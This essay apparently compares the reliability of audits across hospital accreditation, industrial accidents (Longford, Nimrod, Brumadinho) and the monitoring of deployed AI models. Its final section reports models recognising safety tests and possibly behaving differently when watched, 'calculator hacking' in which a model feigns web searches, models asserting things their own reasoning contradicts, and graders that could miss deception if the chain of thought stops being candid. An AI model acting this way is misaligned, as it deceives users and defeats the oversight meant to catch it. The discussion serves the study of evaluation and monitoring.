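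CMS's disparity rate counts deficiencies that the state found and the accreditor missed, but not those that the accreditor found and the state missed. CMS judges accreditors against state inspectors, who presumably overlook things too. If CMS published both sets of findings in full, researchers could try to estimate how many deficiencies both teams missed, using capture–recapture. The estimate would probably be too low, because both teams inspect against much the same conditions.

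Even with these reservations, the results reflect poorly on the accreditors. If the 99 hospitals were typical of the 3,332, accreditors would have missed a serious deficiency at about 1,400 of them, or about 1,100 at the lower end of the confidence interval.

### Measuring the misses did not reduce them

CMS says that disparity rates have been above an acceptable level for most types of facility since fiscal 2000. It discussed the results with accreditors, but says the rates barely changed for years, particularly for fire safety.

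One likely reason is that the penalties fell mainly on the hospitals. When the state found a serious deficiency, CMS withdrew the hospital's accredited status for Medicare purposes and put it under state supervision until it complied. The accreditor received an analysis of its errors and kept its customers. In the Gujarat trial, the auditors' pay depended on the back-checks, and false reports fell sharply. The two programmes differ in too many ways to prove that pay explains the different results, but I doubt feedback alone would do much to improve an inspector whose income comes from the organisations it inspects.

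During those years CMS also graded the accreditors on whether they sent letters on time, included the required information and kept their database entries up to date. Their average scores from 2017 to 2019 were between 85% and 99%, and CMS retired most of the measures in 2020 because the scores were consistently high. It acknowledged that the measures were administrative and did not assess how well the accreditors judged compliance, so the scores would have misled anyone who took them as a sign that the system was working well.

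A CMS (2026) fact sheet lists concerns about accreditors that also sell consulting to the hospitals they inspect, often shortly before an inspection. The consulting can include a mock inspection with a written report. This may improve a hospital, but it also gives the accreditor a reason to avoid finding fault with a client it has just advised. The new rules limit such consulting.

### Hospitals change while inspectors are present

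The state and the accreditor also share the problem that staff know when inspectors are in the building. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) tested whether this affects patients, using visits by The Joint Commission, whose inspectors arrive without notice and typically stay for a week.

*Lower Mortality During TJC Surveys* examined Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. It compared patients admitted during an inspection with patients admitted in the three weeks before or after it, adjusting for differences in the patients' health and background. Because each hospital is compared with itself, permanent differences in quality between hospitals cannot explain the result.

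Patients admitted during inspection weeks were less likely to die within 30 days. The difference was largest at major teaching hospitals, where the death rate was 6.41% in ordinary weeks and 5.93% in inspection weeks. After adjustment, the difference at these hospitals was 0.38 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 260 admissions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.74 points, so the true effect could be nearly twice as large or close to zero.

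Neither the number of admissions nor the length of stay changed significantly, which makes it less likely that hospitals achieved this by turning patients away or sending the sickest ones elsewhere. The adjustment for patients' health also makes a change in the mix of patients a less likely explanation, though it can account only for what the records contain.

The researchers did not establish what the staff did differently. Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017) reports that preventable pressure ulcers and non-fatal cardiac arrests were no less common during inspections, and that complications after surgery fell only slightly. Jena, one of the researchers, had thought the inspectors' arrival, which he called "an enormous fire drill", might harm patients by distracting staff. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, he suggests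 that staff who know they are being watched may pay closer attention. This is plausible, but the rates of ulcers, cardiac arrests and complications changed too little to confirm it.

If staff take more care during an inspection, inspectors see a hospital that is safer than it was the week before. A nurse may check a patient's medication differently when watched, while a fire barrier will look the same. An inspection is therefore better evidence about buildings and equipment than about everyday behaviour. Re-inspecting the hospital doesn't solve this problem, because staff will notice the second team as well.

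The study could also understate the effect. Some hospitals have told CMS that they know when an "unannounced" inspection is due, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting*. An accreditor may come in the same month of every cycle, or may ask the hospital to pay a bill or confirm its address shortly before the visit. A hospital that expects an inspection may start behaving better a few weeks early. Those weeks were part of the comparison period, so early improvement would have made the measured difference smaller.

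### Watching the accreditors at work

From June 2027, CMS will send observers on the accreditor's own inspection to judge how well the inspectors work, instead of sending a second team afterwards. A "process disparity rate" (CMS, 2026) will replace the old disparity rate. CMS had proposed using both methods, but most commenters on the re-inspections wanted them phased out or dropped. They complained that two full inspections within 60 days were a burden, that CMS had too few surveyors for the workload, and that comparing results from two different dates was unfair.

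Watching inspectors work can show why they miss problems, which comparing two reports cannot. In a pilot of 30 inspections from June 2018 to August 2019, observers saw some accreditors stick to a strict timetable even when a finding needed more investigation. Some preferred yes-or-no questions to a deeper look, and CMS thought this could cause them to miss subtle, hospital-wide problems. Inspectors may also have accepted verbal assurances of compliance without checking documents or watching the work.

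These habits produce the same errors repeatedly. If an inspector accepts a manager's word that staff test the fire alarms, asking the same question at another 50 hospitals will not reveal whether anyone tests them.

The weakness of the new approach is that the accreditor's inspectors will know that CMS is watching them. CMS had worried that accreditors would send their best teams to observed inspections, but says the pilot removed this concern because the same inspectors rarely turned up twice. That is some evidence that accreditors did not use a special team, but it does not show that the inspectors worked as they would unobserved. If hospital staff work differently in front of inspectors, inspectors may well do so in front of CMS. The accreditors also knew about the pilot observations in advance. CMS wants to stop telling them beforehand, but says it may have to be flexible because coordinating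 two teams is difficult.

Observers can also point out mistakes during the inspection, so that the accreditor can correct them immediately. This helps the hospital, but it makes the observed inspection less representative of the accreditor's other inspections. One accreditor complained that observers had marked it down for methods they personally disliked, without having to justify the criticism. CMS agreed that personal preference should not affect the ratings.

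I think CMS is giving up too much by replacing re-inspections with observations. The re-inspections had flaws, but they produced an estimate of how many hospitals still had serious deficiencies after an accreditor approved them. An observer can confirm that an inspector followed a good procedure and still not know what the procedure missed. CMS could have kept a small number of re-inspections alongside the observations, perhaps mostly of buildings, where the 60-day gap matters least.

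### Complaints find different faults

CMS can also check an accreditor's report by having the state investigate when a complaint about an accredited hospital suggests a serious breach. In fiscal 2019 there were 3,491 of these complaint inspections at hospitals, compared with 119 re-inspections when psychiatric hospitals are included.

Routine re-inspections and complaint inspections found different kinds of problems. In the routine re-inspections of fiscal 2019 and early 2020, 48 of the 67 hospitals with a serious deficiency had one involving the building, most often fire safety. In complaint inspections from fiscal 2019 to 2021, the state cited accredited hospitals for 1,210 serious deficiencies. Patients' rights accounted for 388 of these, nursing services for 206 and infection control for 144. Buildings were not among the five most common categories.

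A patient is unlikely to notice a gap in a fire barrier above the ceiling, but will notice when nobody answers the call button at night. An inspector who visits for a week with a list of conditions tends to find the gap and miss the unanswered calls. Some of the difference between the findings of complaint and routine inspections is selection bias, since a complaint inspection starts with a particular allegation and usually concentrates on it. The figures therefore do not measure how common each problem is across hospitals, but they do show that complaints lead inspectors to serious faults that are much less prominent in routine inspections.

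Accreditors already visited every hospital they accredited, so adding more hospitals to their rounds would have done little. At 42 of 99 hospitals, a second inspector found a deficiency that the first had missed, which is the largest gain that can be measured directly from CMS's figures. But the second inspector checked essentially the same requirements by similar methods, and mostly found the kinds of fault that the first was supposed to find. Complaints and death records provide evidence from the rest of the year, when no inspector is present.

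Complaints and death rates are also the only sources here that could reveal harm from something the Medicare conditions do not cover. If a hospital introduced equipment with a fault that nobody had foreseen, both inspectors could approve the hospital while patients complained or died at a higher rate. Complaints would reveal the fault only if someone noticed the harm and connected it with the hospital. Death rates do not have this limitation, but they vary too much by chance to reveal small effects. In the study of inspection weeks, a fall of nearly 6% in deaths at major teaching hospitals was barely distinguishable from chance, even with five years of data. A fault that killed a few patients a year at one hospital would almost certainly be undetectable in its overall death rate.

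## Accidents at operators that had passed their audits

An explosion leaves no doubt that a hazard was present, unlike a slight rise in a hospital's death rate. Investigators can then compare the operator's risk analysis with what outside assessors examined. After an explosion at an Australian gas plant, they found the hazard missing from the operator's analysis. After the loss of a British military aircraft, they found that engineers had listed the hazard but left it unresolved. Before a Brazilian dam collapsed, an auditor had calculated the risk and accepted the result.

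### The hazard study that Esso never did

On 25 September 1998, a heat exchanger at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Victoria, broke open and released a cloud of flammable vapour. The cloud drifted to a gas-fired heater about 170 metres away and ignited. Two workers died, eight others were injured, and homes and factories across the state lost their gas supply for weeks.

Pumps that supplied the vessel with hot oil had stopped that morning. Without the oil, the vessel cooled from its normal temperature of about 100°C to around −48°C, and its steel became brittle. About four hours later workers restarted a pump, and the stress of warming up cracked a weld. The Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, which relied heavily on an earlier Royal Commission, found that the operators and supervisors did not know about this danger and had no current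 procedure for dealing with it. People outside Esso already understood it. One fitter, who had learned about it in the Navy, recognised the danger and left by bicycle just before the explosion.

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, could have found the hazard. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, there were no flow or the temperature were too low. Esso had done these studies on its newer gas plants at Longford. It budgeted for one on Gas Plant 1, the oldest, every year from 1995 to 1998 but never carried it out, and the Royal Commission could find no satisfactory explanation.

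The planned HAZOP also weakened a 1994 risk assessment of Gas Plant 1, which concentrated on broken equipment and operator error and left process upsets for the HAZOP to cover the following year. Esso reviewed its riskiest sites every three years, so another assessment was due in 1997. In 1996, however, the company switched to a five-year interval for all sites, which moved the next assessment to 1999.

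In March and April 1998 an external team assessed Esso's safety management system and reported that Esso had applied it successfully, with a high level of management involvement. The Royal Commission concluded that the team's method must have been flawed, because the team had missed serious deficiencies, particularly at Gas Plant 1.

An assessor working from Esso's list of hazards would have seen nothing to suggest that a cold vessel might be dangerous. The length of the list may even have been reassuring, since Esso had assessed 390 risk scenarios for its operations in the area, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* (1999). But the missing HAZOP breached Esso's own procedures, which required these studies on its major existing plants. The team could have discovered this without knowing anything about brittle steel, by comparing a list of plants with a list of completed studies. It may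 never have made the comparison, or may have noticed the gap and thought it minor.

An auditor can therefore discover that an operator has not analysed part of its operation without knowing what the analysis would find. This is much easier than finding the hazard directly, and requires only a complete list of what the operator runs.

Incident reports would have been less useful, because even an auditor who read all of them in September 1998 would not have found the most relevant incident. On 28 August, the hot oil at Longford had stopped flowing in a similar way, but the vessels stayed warm enough not to fail. Nobody reported it, because staff rarely reported a process upset unless it injured someone or damaged property.

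### An independent adviser on the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, to investigate the wider reasons for the loss, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described the cause as fuel leaking onto hot pipes. The fire broke out in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

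Since 2002, regulations had required military aircraft to have a safety case, which was meant to identify and deal with potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

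Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. These included the hazard of fuel near the hot duct, which later destroyed XV230. BAE gave the ministry and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the job. According to Bruxelles2 (2009), the Review found that BAE had deliberately failed to warn its customer of the extent of the danger, and had made only vague recommendations.

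QinetiQ could have discovered this by picking a few entries at random and asking to see how BAE had closed each one. If 40% of the hazards were open, a random sample of five would have included at least one open hazard with probability 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. A sample of ten would have raised the probability to more than 99%.

This failure most resembles an audit that finds a fault but reports it in a form that leads to no action. The dangerous duct was on the list, but neither the company that wrote the list nor the adviser who was supposed to check it made the customer deal with the duct. The adviser's nominal independence did little good if the adviser took the manufacturer's word that the analysis was complete.

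Many people also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This is weak evidence for the kind of safety an aircraft needs, and the record included at least one serious failure. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The Review considered that this should have served as a warning.

### A dam that passed by a narrow margin

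Dam I at Vale's Córrego do Feijão iron mine, near Brumadinho in Brazil, held back tailings, the wet waste left after processing ore. On 25 January 2019 its face collapsed in under ten seconds, and about 9.7 million cubic metres of mud flowed out within five minutes. The Construction Index's *Expert panel releases report on Brazilian dam collapse* (2019) puts the death toll at almost 300.

The hazard was liquefaction, in which loose, wet material suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. Five months earlier TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company working for Vale, had completed a 126-page audit of the dam that included a liquefaction calculation. The audit therefore shows little about unmodelled hazards, but a good deal about how an auditor can examine a known hazard and still pass the structure.

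A dam's factor of safety is roughly its available strength divided by the strength needed to prevent collapse, so a dam at 1.0 is on the point of failing. Emerman (2019), in *English-Language Summary of the Last Safety Audit of the Failed Dam*, reports that TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 for liquefaction and compared it with a threshold of 1.05, so the dam passed.

The threshold of 1.05 allowed for errors in the calculation method but not in its inputs, and the auditors had used average values for the strength of the saturated tailings. If the tailings were 8% weaker throughout than the calculation assumed, the factor of safety would fall to 1.0. Emerman, an American consultant, points out that the Canadian Dam Association recommends a factor of at least 1.5, which would leave room for an error of a third.

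The auditors also had good reason to doubt their figures. The calculation depended on piezometers, instruments that measure water pressure inside the dam, and some of their readings put the water level above the ground. Other records were missing without explanation. The inclinometers, which measure how far the dam has shifted, were all installed incorrectly. Cows had damaged most of the internal drainage tubes, and some siphons were upside down. Earlier audits had reported many of the drainage problems, but Vale still had not corrected them.

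Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the audit still certified the dam as sound and as meeting the minimum legal requirements for stability, while raising concerns about drainage and monitoring. Emerman argues that TÜV SÜD never claimed that the dam met generally recognised safety guidelines, only that its factor of safety was above 1. That distinction is correct, but a reader who sees only the certificate will miss it.

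A larger sample of dams would not have helped, because the auditors visited this dam and checked it for the right hazard. The audit failed partly because the criteria set the pass mark too close to collapse, and partly because serious findings led to recommendations when they should have prevented a pass. Without trustworthy water readings, an auditor cannot know whether the factor of safety is 1.09. Under a stricter rule, the auditors would have withheld the certificate until Vale had repaired the instruments.

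Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019), in *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*, confirmed that the dam was only marginally stable. They concluded that slow internal movement and a slight loss of strength after heavy rain had together been enough to make it collapse. The tailings were also brittle, so they could lose their strength after very little movement. Older field and laboratory tests had already provided some of the evidence for this brittleness.

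The trigger remains in dispute. The panel used computer simulations to rule out the drilling under way on the dam that day, but Brazil's Federal Police concluded in 2021 that exploratory drilling had caused the liquefaction. Either explanation counts against a certificate of stability, because a dam should survive rain or a borehole.

According to Mining Technology's *Dam disaster at Vale mine in Brazil caused by excess water*, Vale's legal advisers appointed the panel, which did not assess corporate or personal responsibility. The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel* quotes a complaint by Lindsay Newland Bowker, who runs a database of tailings dam failures. She wanted to know whether anyone had competently applied the best available methods of stability analysis while the dam was in use, but the panel's terms did not allow it to address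 that question. The panel's report is good evidence of why the dam collapsed but less helpful on why it passed its audit.

### What process safety practitioners think of audits

People who work in hazardous industries mostly trust audits. Risktec's *Internal auditing of process safety* describes a survey that Allford did for a master's degree in 2014. About 86% of respondents considered internal audits effective. A smaller majority thought audits offered more than assisted self-assessment, because auditors probe deeply enough to uncover major hazards the site did not know about.

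This opinion is encouraging and addresses the right question, but the evidence behind it is limited. Allford approached about 70 process safety professionals, all at companies belonging to the European Process Safety Centre, which sponsored the research. Risktec does not report how many replied. The margin of error on the 86% would be about eight percentage points if all 70 did, and about 15 if only 20 did. People who care about auditing were probably more likely to answer, and many of them would have been judging their own work or their employer's.

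The survey also collected opinions rather than examples. A respondent who remembers an auditor finding something surprising may be thinking of a hazard missing from the site's analysis or of a known hazard with a broken safeguard, and the difference matters a great deal. A count of the hazards that auditors had added to the sites' risk analyses would be more convincing.

Allford also asked respondents to imagine a major accident following an audit. About 30% agreed that this would mean the audit had failed, and about 70% disagreed. Around 60% thought people expected more of audits than they could deliver.

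The majority has a point, because an accident can follow a competent audit. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, a random audit of 50 with a perfect check still missed the fault 35% of the time. This defence is reasonable when the auditor happened not to draw the faulty item. It is much less reasonable when an adviser has the list of hazards and does not ask how many are still open, or when an auditor relies on instruments that he has just described as unreliable.

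The role of luck is also harder to assess when auditors choose their own samples. Allford surveyed how companies organise their audits and found that most let the audit team choose what to inspect, and only some selected at random. More than half staffed their audits entirely with people from other sites in the same business. These auditors know where problems usually occur, but Allford warns that they may share the blind spots of the site they are auditing. Elsewhere he says that audits identify sites that have become too inward-looking and temporary ways of working that have become permanent. An experienced auditor can make these valuable discoveries without a list of every hazard.

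### Following an accident scenario in depth

One proposed remedy is for auditors to trace a few possible accidents from start to finish, instead of checking every part of the management system. After the 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England, the regulator found that audits had checked whether a safety system was in place, but not whether it was any good or anyone used it. Starting with a particular accident makes it harder for auditors to check only the paperwork.

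Ellison (2015), in *Process safety management and the deep dive audit*, describes a deep dive audit that takes about three days, whereas a conventional audit can take up to three weeks. On the first day the auditors read the site's hazard studies and choose several serious accident scenarios. They then identify the barriers that should prevent each accident or limit its effects, such as alarms, relief valves and emergency procedures. For each barrier they check the design, look at the equipment, read the maintenance records and ask the staff how it works, then give a verdict in their report.

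Ellison recommends two auditors, one experienced in operations and management systems and the other in plant engineering. He says the audits commonly find disabled alarms, uncertified electrical equipment in explosive atmospheres and gaps in the testing of lightning protection, and that some operators did not know the emergency procedures. Finding these problems in three days is useful, but Ellison works for ABB Consulting, which sells the audits, and he gives no figures on whether sites that buy them have fewer accidents. He presents the method as an addition to conventional audits, which cover more of the management system.

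Physical checks catch problems that documents don't show. *Risk-Based Safety Management Auditing* (Blackmore and Shannon, 1995) describes about 20 audits of offshore companies by the British safety regulator. On one construction project, the auditors found complete quality documentation for a fire detection system that nobody had installed. On another, isolation valves were upside down and the emergency shutdown system connected to them could not work, although the records included full proof tests. An auditor who checked only the documents, whether a random sample or all of them, would have passed both projects.

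Following a scenario would probably have worked for the Nimrod. The list of hazards included fuel near a hot duct, and an auditor who chose that hazard would have asked what kept the fuel away from the heat and what would put out a fire. The aircraft had no means of putting out a fire there. The benefit is less clear at Brumadinho, because the auditors had already found the drains and instruments in poor condition. More detail would have helped only if it had persuaded them to withhold the certificate.

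Ellison's auditors choose their scenarios from the site's hazard studies. At Longford, they would have started from the same incomplete analysis that misled everyone else, because Gas Plant 1 had no HAZOP. Blackmore and Shannon's audits had a similar limitation, because the auditors used the operator's safety case to help identify the main risks and assumed in part that specialists had already dealt with hazards in the design.

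This weakness seems fairly easy to reduce. Auditors could take some scenarios from accidents at similar plants, from employees who have worked in other industries, or from alarms that staff have learned to ignore. At Longford, alarms for high liquid levels sounded so often that operators regarded them as a nuisance. An auditor who had chosen one of those alarms and asked what was the worst that could happen would have started with the cold liquid that later chilled the vessel. The auditor might still have stopped too early, but would not have depended on Esso having listed the hazard.

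### Hindsight and the accidents that never happened

After an accident, investigators know which hazard to look for, so the warnings seem clearer to them than they were. The Royal Commission thought it inconceivable that a HAZOP would have missed the factors behind the Longford explosion. According to O'Meara's *Impact of the Esso Verdicts on Engineering Practice*, an expert witness for Esso disagreed in principle, saying that a HAZOP's results are neither predictable nor guaranteed. The prosecution argued that, beyond reasonable doubt, a competent team would have found the hazard, and the jury convicted Esso.

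The Commission's case is stronger than most judgements made in hindsight, because "no flow" and "low temperatures" are among the standard prompts in Esso's own method. A team would have had to consider them even if nobody expected trouble. However, a hazard study that Esso commissioned in 1997 for a modification at Gas Plant 1 identified the possibility of cold liquid spilling into the oil stream, but dismissed it as insignificant without examining what it could do to the existing vessels. A HAZOP team might have made the same mistake, although its instructions would have made this less likely.

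Inquiries also have more time and money than auditors. After the Brumadinho dam collapse, the expert panel drilled new holes, tested reconstructed samples of the tailings and ran three-dimensional simulations, all for a single dam. Routine auditors can't be expected to find everything that such an investigation can, but it is fair to blame them for ignoring problems they did find.

A more serious problem is that audits followed by accidents are a biased sample of all audits. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plants have a dangerous fault, and one in twenty unrepaired faults causes an explosion. If good audits find 80 of the faults and the operators repair them, there will be one explosion. If poor audits find only 20, there will be four. In both cases, every plant that explodes has passed its audit, and each inquiry will describe an auditor who missed the fault. Someone who reads only the inquiries cannot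 tell whether the audits prevent most accidents or few.

To judge how well audits identify unsafe plants, one would need the number of plants audited and the number of accidents among them, and preferably a comparison with similar unaudited plants. Some of this information should exist for tailings dams. The state of Minas Gerais has 364 tailings dams, and 50 dams in the state used the same cheap and fragile method of construction as Dam I, which also stood there. If their audit reports were public, researchers could find out how many had a factor of safety close to 1, unreliable instruments or repeated warnings about drainage. If most did and only one or two collapsed, those signs would be poor predictors of collapse, although they would still be good reasons to repair a dam.

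The same missing comparison makes it hard to judge individual warning signs. Inquiries found a postponed study at Longford and open hazards in the Nimrod's safety case, but postponed studies and open hazards must also be common in organisations that have never had a major accident and so have never faced such an inquiry.

Three accidents are still enough to disprove the claim that a favourable audit means the serious hazards are under control. They also reveal specific mistakes that other auditors can look for, such as taking a supplier's word that an analysis is complete. The back-checks in Gujarat and the repeat inspections of American hospitals are much better evidence of how often audits miss faults, because researchers and officials chose those cases before anyone knew how they would turn out.

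The audits that worked are harder to count, because no inquiry records the deaths they prevented. When the British auditors found the missing fire detection system, for example, the company could install it, possibly preventing deaths in a fire on that platform.

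## Sampling the records of deployed AI systems

An AI developer often has a written record of what its model did, including when nothing went wrong, and can search it before anyone is hurt. Users also put models in situations that no tester has thought of, so records of real use are an obvious place to look for unanticipated hazards. OpenAI has found one clear case of a new misbehaviour this way, and it was fairly mild. The more alarming discoveries of 2026 came from test records, mostly after an alarm or a problem reported by another company prompted someone to read them.

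### When a model recognises a test

A safety evaluation is a good guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make its behaviour differ. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its ordinary work but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. Testers will see misbehaviour in 0.01% of cases and underestimate its rate a hundredfold.

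*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of tests of their behaviour.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports how easily a model can tell tests from real use. The researchers showed records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. The copy labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from every kind of conventional test, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

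A model that can recognise a test when asked may still not think about it while working, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. In tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims of its own, the model wrote in 26.8% of cases that its alignment was being evaluated. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations. The researchers found no such statements in the coding and mathematics tests, so the problem seems worst in the tests meant to establish whether a model is trustworthy.

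Records of real use largely avoid this problem, because real use contains few signs of a test. But the records contain only situations that users create, and a dangerous request may be too rare to appear in a sample. Williams and colleagues still recommend conventional tests for deliberately stressing models.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Because the records of an existing model do not show how its successor will behave, OpenAI replays them with the new model. Researchers draw messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, delete everything after each message, and have the new model write the next response. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed, and another model counts how often each listed kind occurs. These counts serve as forecasts, which the researchers check after the release directly against counts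 from real conversations with the new model.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including slightly refined versions of categories from a post that three of the researchers published in December 2025.

The sampling frame covered only ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. It left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, business customers on the Enterprise plan, conversations with attached files, and all use through OpenAI's programming interface or its coding tool, Codex. Some of these exclusions protect privacy and others were technical, but people may well use temporary chats for the subjects where a bad answer would do the most harm.

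The new misbehaviour was "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues say their audit would have exposed this before release, but they ran it in retrospect, when they already knew about the behaviour. They know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT conversations during the period, so the method has had one success in one attempt. They call this limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity, particularly since the behaviour was relatively common.

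For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new type of misbehaviour. The researchers had calculated in advance what such a result would rule out, assuming that the audit would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times. A type that occurs in 0.00286% of cases would appear 20 times on average in a sample of this size, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten new types at least this common, the chance of missing one or more of them is at most 5%.

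The rule of three would give a bound nearly seven times lower, about 0.0004%, but only if auditors can recognise a new misbehaviour from a single example. Even the researchers' more cautious bound depends on auditors never overlooking a type of misbehaviour that has ten examples in the sample. At two billion queries a day, a misbehaviour with a rate just below the cautious bound could still happen about 57,000 times a day.

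Very rare behaviour is even harder to detect. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias afterwards. This would not help with a failure that arises only from an ability the previous model lacked, because the old conversations might never require that ability.

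### How well the forecasts did

The forecasts were often useful, but the exceptions were large. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of its tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
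| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, the only behaviour the method had discovered. Williams and colleagues expected it to become much rarer in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common, so their forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

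The researchers traced most of the large errors to the simulation. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the results still differed from the model's original behavior in the real product. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause.

OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, the researchers looked at kinds of prohibited content whose frequency had changed by at least half. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in seven. This is a good argument for using random samples to estimate a rate, since a collection of known failures is a biased sample of use.

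Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, replaying conversations did no better overall than the much simpler forecast that nothing would change from the previous model. Replaying did better in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least half. Developers most need a warning about those categories, but nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

The researchers registered their predictions publicly, then revised them in April 2026 after improving the simulation. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but they had not yet looked at the results. They also corrected errors after seeing the outcomes, and report that both corrections made the comparison less favourable to their method. Few of the auditors discussed so far have documented their own mistakes as clearly.

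The same AI graders produced both the forecasts and the measurements after release, so if they overlook some instances of deception both times, the forecast may still look accurate. Similarly, the back-checks in Gujarat could not reveal a pollutant that neither team measured. For some categories, the graders also rely on the model's chain of thought being candid. If a model stopped writing down its doubts, it would appear to have stopped stating things it believed untrue, even if it had not.

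Replaying is most difficult for AI agents, because their actions change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding work, the researchers had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When that model had access to the original records, the code and similar past responses, an AI judge could do little better than guess which records were real.

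### What outsiders can learn without the records

Developers hold the best records of use, so an outside auditor needs another source. One option is WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models. The average forecast of a model's misbehaviour rate was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent records. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly identified the better-behaved of two models about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could therefore roughly estimate common misbehaviour without the developer's permission, although conversations from 2023 contain little of the long agent work that models do now.

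Another option is to let outsiders ask questions about the developer's records without reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built for this purpose, now called Anthropic Insights. A researcher writes a question, such as what task the user is working on, and Claude answers it for every conversation in a sample. The software groups similar answers, and Claude writes a description of each group. The researcher receives the descriptions and the size of each group, but not the conversations.

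In a spring 2026 pilot, three outside teams each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. The teams came from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic (2026), the agreements let the company review the work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that would help people misuse Claude, but otherwise left the teams free to publish unwelcome findings.

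The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over consequential work, meaning tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. The finding is relevant to deciding which failures to test for, and it came from a question that Anthropic had not set. However, none of the teams was looking for dangerous behaviour by Claude. Oxford studied users' feelings and METR studied how much time coding agents save, so the pilot did not test whether outsiders can find unmodelled hazards this way.

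The tool's design would make that difficult. To protect users' privacy, it drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and it may merge small groups that have little in common. Suppose a new kind of harm appears in 20 of 250,000 conversations. That is nearly three times the frequency OpenAI's audit was designed to detect, but with a minimum group size of 50, it would not appear as its own group. Nor would the types seen only once, which a Good–Turing estimate is calculated from.

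Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed, though they did link one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in response. A larger minimum is a reasonable way to protect people, but it will hide more of the rare cases.

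Grouping can also hide common behaviour, because each conversation goes into only one group for each open question. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on its website cover several topics. A dangerous exchange at the end of a long conversation about cooking could be grouped under cooking.

The descriptions can also overstate harm. Claude's instructions favour labels that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and if Claude is asked to find a problem in every conversation, it will supply one, however trivial. Anthropic gives the example of ordinary agreement with a user being described as "uncritical sycophancy". It advises researchers not to use the descriptions to measure how common a harm is. Its published accuracy figures cover only the topics of conversations, because it did not validate the tool's judgements of how Claude behaved.

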